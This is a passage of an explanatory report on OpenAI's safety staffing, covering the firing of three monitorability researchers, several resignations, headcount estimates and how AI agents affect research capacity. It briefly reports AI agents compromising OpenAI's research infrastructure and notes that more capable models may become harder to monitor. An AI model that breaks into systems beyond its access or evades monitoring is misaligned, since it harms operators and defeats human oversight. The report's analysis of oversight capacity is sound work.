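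Soon after the reported closure, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because it had found that the model's hacking ability had reached the level the company calls "critical". Preparedness existed to detect this kind of danger, so somebody was still doing that part of its job. OpenAI did not say who decided to slow the work, and the testing behind the decision may have begun before the reorganisation.

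### Three dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at the end of September or on 1 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October, the three published an open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI publicly defended its decision on X the next day. In the letter, the researchers wrote that OpenAI had fired them "last week", which points to a date between Monday 28 September and the Journal's report that Thursday. Some accounts make it look as if the firings happened on 9 October because OpenAI defended them that day.

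All three belong in a narrow count. Korbak and Balesni worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, the ability to detect planned misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Wang helped lead a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni worked on the same investigation.

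OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Chan, OpenAI did not give more specific reasons.

The researchers gave much more detail. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was still writing its policies while it was under way. Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood.

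Balesni had been working with other organisations on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

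Wang's case concerned an email account that an executive had given her access to for recruiting. She later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it did not, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied telling The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, arguing that such a leak would have damaged their own work. They had also heard a rumour about a board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

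The accounts differ mainly about which rules applied, rather than what the researchers did. The researchers agree that Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside organisations, but say this was part of their jobs. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the policies or the findings of the investigation. The three researchers' detailed denial is easier to check than OpenAI's general accusation, but they wrote it in their own defence, and OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little about former employees. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 involved a similar dispute about what he could share with outside researchers.

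The letter gives a fairly favourable picture of OpenAI before the dismissals. The former employees wrote that they had been able to disagree openly, raise safety concerns and consult independent experts, and that they were proud of the Hugging Face investigation. This is some evidence against the view that OpenAI had already silenced its safety staff by 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about AGI risk. But the letter writers now feared that their former colleagues would be afraid to speak, because conduct that seemed normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next.

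They asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations and to keep a promise Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. That promise also makes safety staff harder to count, because an evaluator from METR could spend months testing models inside OpenAI without appearing in its headcount. Outside researchers on the Safety Fellowship that OpenAI launched in April 2026 would not appear either, unless OpenAI puts them on the payroll.

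### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned at almost the same time. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The Atlantic published his essay on 3 October. That day, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that he had left "last week", so he resigned either shortly before the three dismissals or within days of them. The title of Sputnik's article, *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), exaggerates his rank. He ran the transparency team within Safety Systems, while Jain was the head of safety.

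Robinson wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". In passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He thought leading AI companies needed the kind of rigour found in nuclear power plants.

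OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures. It has long defended gradual release, arguing that people learn things from real use that they cannot learn in a laboratory. Robinson's objection is strongest for failures that nobody can undo, since a company can't learn from a catastrophe and try again. TechCrunch reported no link between his resignation and the dismissals.

Robinson also wrote that, after three and a half years, he was among the longest-serving people at OpenAI. Growth explains much of this. The company's workforce had multiplied while he was there, so most of its staff would have been newer than him even if nobody had left.

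### Who left and who only moved

Nine people with safety or ethics jobs are publicly known to have left between early 2025 and early October 2026. Only one of them, Andrea Vallone, left before 2026, about a year after Brundage, according to Gizmodo.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea Vallone | Safety research on mental health | Late 2025 |
| Josh Achiam | Chief futurist, earlier head of Mission Alignment | July 2026 |
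| Johannes Heidecke | Head of Safety Systems | July 2026 (announced) |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Led safety teams and the Safety Advisory Group | July 2026 |
| Chloé Bakalar | Head of ethics | By August 2026 |
| David Robinson | Head of transparency in Safety Systems | Late September or early October 2026 |
| Tomek Korbak | Monitoring of models' reasoning | Fired by 1 October 2026 |
| Jasmine Wang | Safety cases | Fired by 1 October 2026 |
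| Mikita Balesni | Alignment tests and monitoring | Fired by 1 October 2026 |

Another eight people changed jobs inside the company: Candela, Scandinaro and the six members of Mission Alignment other than Achiam, assuming Platformer's count of seven included him. Of these, only Candela clearly moved out of safety work. The July merger affected far more people, but most of them seem to have kept their jobs under a new chain of command.

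Eight of the nine left after May 2026, when Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI had about 200 safety staff. Eight people are 4% of that broad count, which looks like a small loss. The real share could be higher, because journalists are more likely to notice a department head's resignation than a junior engineer's. It could also be slightly lower, since Bakalar and Achiam may not have belonged to the teams Kolter was counting.

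A narrow count of the losses would include between three and seven people. The three who were fired clearly belong in it, and Vallone and Bakalar probably don't. Whether to include the other four is a matter of judgement, because they managed or wrote about work on both current and future systems.

Achiam had joined OpenAI in 2017, Agarwal in about 2020 and Heidecke in 2021, so within about a month the company lost three people who had worked there since before ChatGPT. The researchers it fired had arrived more recently. Wang had returned in 2025, and Korbak and Balesni had also joined after starting a paper with her on monitoring models' reasoning. These researchers were probably not among the 30 people in Kokotajlo's estimate. If so, firing them reduced the number of AGI safety staff in 2026 but not the share of the 2024 group still at OpenAI.

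## About 200 safety staff in a company of thousands

Zico Kolter gave the broadest count of OpenAI's safety staff on 12 May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that about 200 people there worked on safety. That is more than 12 times the 16 in Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate, but Kolter was counting a much wider group, and OpenAI had grown almost sixfold since late 2023.

### Kolter's testimony

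Hayden Field reported the number in a post from the trial for The Verge, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. Kolter described the groups. Safety Systems works on guardrails and evaluations, Preparedness works on the Preparedness Framework, and the alignment team works on training models in ways that "align with human values". The model policy team develops the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and other teams focus on investigations.

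Kolter chaired the board's Safety and Security Committee, so he had better access to staff figures than any journalist or former employee. He was also a director of a company on trial for abandoning its mission, and a large number of safety staff helped its defence. Field's post gives no date for the count, and it is unclear whether Kolter included contractors and people who spend only part of their time on safety, or whether the groups he listed make up the whole 200.

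Kolter said that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness did before they were closed. This is easy to believe of Superalignment, since OpenAI moved most of its members to other jobs in 2024 and has since advertised for researchers to study misaligned AGI. But he said only "some", so it is unclear how many people do this work.

It is harder to tell how much of AGI Readiness survived. Kolter could be right even though Rosie Campbell saw no suitable job for herself at the company. Other teams certainly still test for dangerous abilities, but OpenAI could drop a subject such as possible AI sentience without affecting any product.

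### Why 200 doesn't show whether 16 was right

Kolter's count of 200 is broader than Kokotajlo's count of 16. It dates from about 20 months later and includes new hires, whom Kokotajlo left out.

Lilian Weng put Safety Systems alone at more than 80 people only three months after Kokotajlo gave his much lower estimate. Nobody reported a hiring spree in between, so Kokotajlo probably left out most of her team.

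The figure of 200 is therefore compatible with very different histories. Kokotajlo may have been exactly right, and OpenAI may then have hired dozens of AGI safety researchers, or none. He may also have overlooked ten people. An error of that size in 2024 would not be visible in a rounded total of 200 in 2026. Testing his estimate would require a staff list from August 2024 that showed what each person was working on.

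The figure of 16 is not the current size of OpenAI's safety staff, and the figure of 200 doesn't prove that the 2024 departures were exaggerated.

### Growth and the safety share

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 in October 2024. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had about 4,500, the latest available total, and wanted about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026). The newspaper cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter.

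Dividing the safety figures by the nearest workforce total gives these shares:

| Date of safety figure | Whom it covers | Safety staff | Workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2024 | AGI safety staff (Kokotajlo) | About 30 | 770 in November 2023 | 3.9% |
| August 2024 | Those of the 30 still at OpenAI (Kokotajlo) | About 16 | 1,700 in October 2024 | 0.9% |
| November 2024 | Safety Systems only (Weng) | More than 80 | 1,700 in October 2024 | At least 4.7% |
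| May 2026 | All safety teams (Kolter) | About 200 | 4,500 in March 2026 | 4.4% |

Without Weng's row, the table would misleadingly seem to show both a sharp drop from 3.9% to 0.9% and a later recovery to 4.4%.

Take the collapse first. The share fell to about a quarter of its former level because people left and because the company grew, and the two effects multiply:

16/30 × 770/1,700 = 0.53 × 0.45 = 0.24

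If nobody had left, the 30 would have fallen to 1.8% of OpenAI's staff by October 2024, because the workforce had grown to 2.2 times its earlier size. If the company had not grown, the remaining 16 would have made up 2.1% of staff. On these figures, growth reduced the share slightly more than the departures did.

That result is uncertain because the dates don't match. Kokotajlo's starting figure may refer to January 2024, and his figure of 16 refers to August, two months before the workforce total. If OpenAI added the same number of people every month, it had about 940 employees in January and 1,530 in August. The share would then have fallen from 3.2% to 1.0%, and departures would have mattered more than growth, since the workforce grew only 1.6 times. If his starting figure refers to November 2023, departures and growth mattered about equally. Either way, growth explains roughly half of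 the fall.

New hires skew the comparison more than the dates do. The 1,700 includes everyone OpenAI had recruited, but the 16 excludes anyone recruited to AGI safety, so the share was bound to fall as the company grew. To keep AGI safety at 3.9% of its workforce, OpenAI would have needed 66 people on it by October 2024, so it would have had to hire 50 in addition to the 16. Nobody has published how many people it hired for AGI safety.

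The recovery is also an illusion, because the 4.4% covers a different group. About 175 of Kolter's 200 people would have to be working on AGI safety for its share alone to have returned to 3.9% by 2026, which is hard to believe because their teams include engineers who build moderation tools. But 43 people would be enough to raise the share above 0.9%, and OpenAI may well have that many.

Weng's figure is a better baseline for Kolter's, since both are counts of whole teams. If Safety Systems had grown as fast as the company, it would have had at least 210 people by March 2026, but Kolter's total was about 200 even with the alignment, preparedness and model policy teams included. So Safety Systems probably grew more slowly than OpenAI, and the share of employees on safety teams probably fell. Reorganisations that moved people out of Weng's old department could have distorted this comparison,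 but Kolter's total would still include anyone who moved to another safety team.

The 4.4% share based on Kolter's figures may also be too high, because OpenAI was hiring quickly when he testified. If it was on course for 8,000 employees by the end of the year, it already had about 5,100 by mid-May, and the 200 safety staff he cited were 3.9% of the company. At 8,000 employees, 200 safety staff would be 2.5%, and keeping the share at 4.4% would take about 355.

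### How much a small share matters

The share of staff working on safety can fall without a drop in safety work, because a company that sells software needs many people outside research. If Weng's and Kolter's counts are even roughly comparable, OpenAI more than doubled its safety staff between them, though part of that increase comes from Kolter's wider definition.

This was already visible in the summer of 2024, when OpenAI hired a chief financial officer, a chief product officer and a head of strategic initiatives while safety researchers were leaving, according to Goldman's article in Fortune. The trend has since become much stronger. Epoch AI, a research group that studies the AI industry, found that sales and related work had risen within a year from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's job openings, and from 17% to 31% at Anthropic, which has a stronger reputation for safety. Much of the increase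 was in technical jobs helping business clients use AI.

Suppose that 28% of the 3,500 people OpenAI planned to add in 2026 went into such jobs. That would be 980 people, almost five times the safety staff. Hiring them would by itself reduce the safety share from 4.4% to 3.6%, even if nobody left a safety team. (Job advertisements are only a rough guide to hiring, so the real number could be quite different.)

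Some safety work should grow with sales, however. More customers mean more abuse to detect and more people who might be harmed, so a company that doubles its business probably needs more investigators and better moderation tools. The number of people needed for alignment research depends instead on how hard the problem is and how soon powerful systems will arrive, and hiring more salespeople doesn't change either. The share of the whole workforce that works on safety is therefore a more sensible measure for product safety than for AGI safety.

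For AGI safety, a fairer comparison would be between the number of researchers working on controlling future models and the number working on making them more capable. OpenAI has published neither number. The size of its research organisation would be only a rough guide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) counts every member of that organisation as a "researcher", including people who build its infrastructure or manage its projects. The organisation has also included the safety teams since July 2026.

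A spokesperson could quote a much higher safety share than a critic from the same staff list, depending on which groups each counted. As a hypothetical example, if the research organisation had 1,500 members, including all 200 safety staff, safety staff would make up 13% of it. If only 50 of those 200 worked on AGI safety, AGI safety staff would make up 3%.

### Safety work by other people

People outside the safety teams also do safety work, as perhaps hundreds did on practical alignment in 2023, by Jan Leike's estimate.

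The company's response to the Hugging Face break-in is a more recent example. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its software environments for training. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and research teams had to change how they ran their experiments. OpenAI says it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Until 6 August, most of the computing power in such experiments on its Astra-class models went into testing the new safety and security measures.

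Many of the people who rebuilt those experiments were presumably ordinary researchers and engineers. For a few weeks they spent part of their time on safety, and the number of safety staff stayed the same.

Computing power is also a tricky measure, as the next step in the same episode shows. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra further because of early evidence that it might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models in the training runs OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. But heavier use of other models made up for about 85% of that drop, so the total amount of training hardly fell.

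Outside organizations also do some of the safety work. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises but don't count as its staff.

All this suggests that 200 is an underestimate of the people who contribute to safety at OpenAI. But the company decides what counts as a contribution, and outsiders can't check. It has not published the size of each safety team or a rule for deciding who belongs to one. A wider definition, like the one behind Leike's larger number, could double the 200 without any hiring. Classing more of the research organisation as safety could do the same, now that one vice president is in charge of both.

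Contributing to safety is also different from being responsible for it. An engineer who spends a tenth of the week on safeguards has other deadlines, and their manager judges them mainly on whether the model ships on time. Ten such engineers together spend as many hours on safety as one full-time researcher, but they are unlikely to investigate a problem for months, as that researcher can.

OpenAI would settle much of this by publishing the number of people on each safety team on a fixed date, and how many of them work mainly on risks from models that don't exist yet.

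### Estimates from outside the company

Without such a table, journalists have made their own counts. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made what she called "a rough estimate" of how AI companies divide their staff. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

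This is close to the 4.4% for OpenAI, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Mentat points out that outsiders don't know which jobs Olson treated as safety. It also gives figures of about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, without making clear whether these are hers. If they are, OpenAI had more than half of the safety staff at the four companies, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had only about 170 between them. That seems low for two companies with large safety programmes, and would suggest that the count used a stricter rule for them or missed people. The 200 may instead have come from reports of Kolter's testimony, so it doesn't independently confirm his figure.

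Olson also wrote that investment in safety jobs looked "like a rounding error" next to the money spent on making AI more powerful. A few per cent of the staff is more than a rounding error, but she has a point about money. If all 200 safety staff earned the $555,000 a year that OpenAI offered its new head of preparedness, they would cost $111 million a year, or about 0.1% of the $110 billion of investment that the company announced in February 2026. The true share is higher, because OpenAI will spend that investment over more than one year and safety research also uses chips, but it would have to be many times higher to match safety's share of the staff.

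A much larger figure that circulates online is too poorly supported to use. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI — Safety Researchers* gives 650 for December 2025, more than three times Kolter's count five months later. The site's own check, dated 31 March 2026, marks the figure as unverifiable. According to the source it cites, the numbers for the safety team "weren't disclosed". That source mentions only that about 1,000 employees in applied engineering, scaling and safety received retention bonuses, without showing how many of them worked on safety. If the 650 were right and covered the same people as Kolter's figure, OpenAI would have lost 450 safety staff in five months, a loss that would surely have been noticed.

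### AI agents and the value of a headcount

OpenAI missed Leike's target of having an automated alignment researcher mostly built by mid-2026. In September 2026 it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, which it expects could also do safety and alignment research.

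Agents already do a large part of the company's research work. OpenAI measures their running time in eight-hour workdays. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI published newer figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the average had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher each day.

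An agent can run all day and produce nothing useful, so multiplying 200 people by 5.7 does not show that OpenAI has the equivalent of another 1,140 safety researchers. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without human help 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, so better agents may explain only part of the increase.

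Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A safety team that mostly monitors experiments might gain much more from agents than one that builds complicated software.

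In a survey in the November report, OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. Taken literally, this means that six people with agents do the work of ten without them, so agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The survey gives a better idea of the agents' value than counting every agent workday as a colleague's, which would give a multiple of 6.7. If the survey result applied to safety staff, the 200 would be doing the work of about 330 people without agents. This is a rough guess, since the question was hypothetical and many of the 200 are not researchers.

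Agents also change what a team costs. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, more than the salary OpenAI offered its head of preparedness. OpenAI itself pays less, but a team's budget for agents can now be about as large as its budget for people. Two safety teams of 20 could get very different amounts done if only one had enough computing power. Superalignment complained in 2024 that it had too little.

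Agents do not automatically help safety catch up, because the researchers who make models more capable have them too. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it cannot assume safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems may become harder to monitor.

People still do the parts of the job that matter most for safety. According to OpenAI, they set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to pause or release a system. Planning made up a tiny part of what its agents wrote in the first eight months of 2026. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed a person to step in at least once. In the November interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop", though one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

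When AI does more research, people may also have more to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematicians can often find such a mistake by reading the argument or by having a computer check a formal version. Alignment experiments are harder to check because a wrong result may look just like a reassuring one.

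Headcount is therefore becoming a poor measure of how much safety research OpenAI produces. It still measures how many people are available to check that research and to object when they think a model is dangerous. If Daniel Filan was right to doubt that people could trust an automated alignment researcher, OpenAI will need those staff more as the agents improve. To judge the total effort, outsiders would also need to know how much agent time and computing power goes to safety. OpenAI's September figures cover its research organisation as a whole and don't separate safety from other research.
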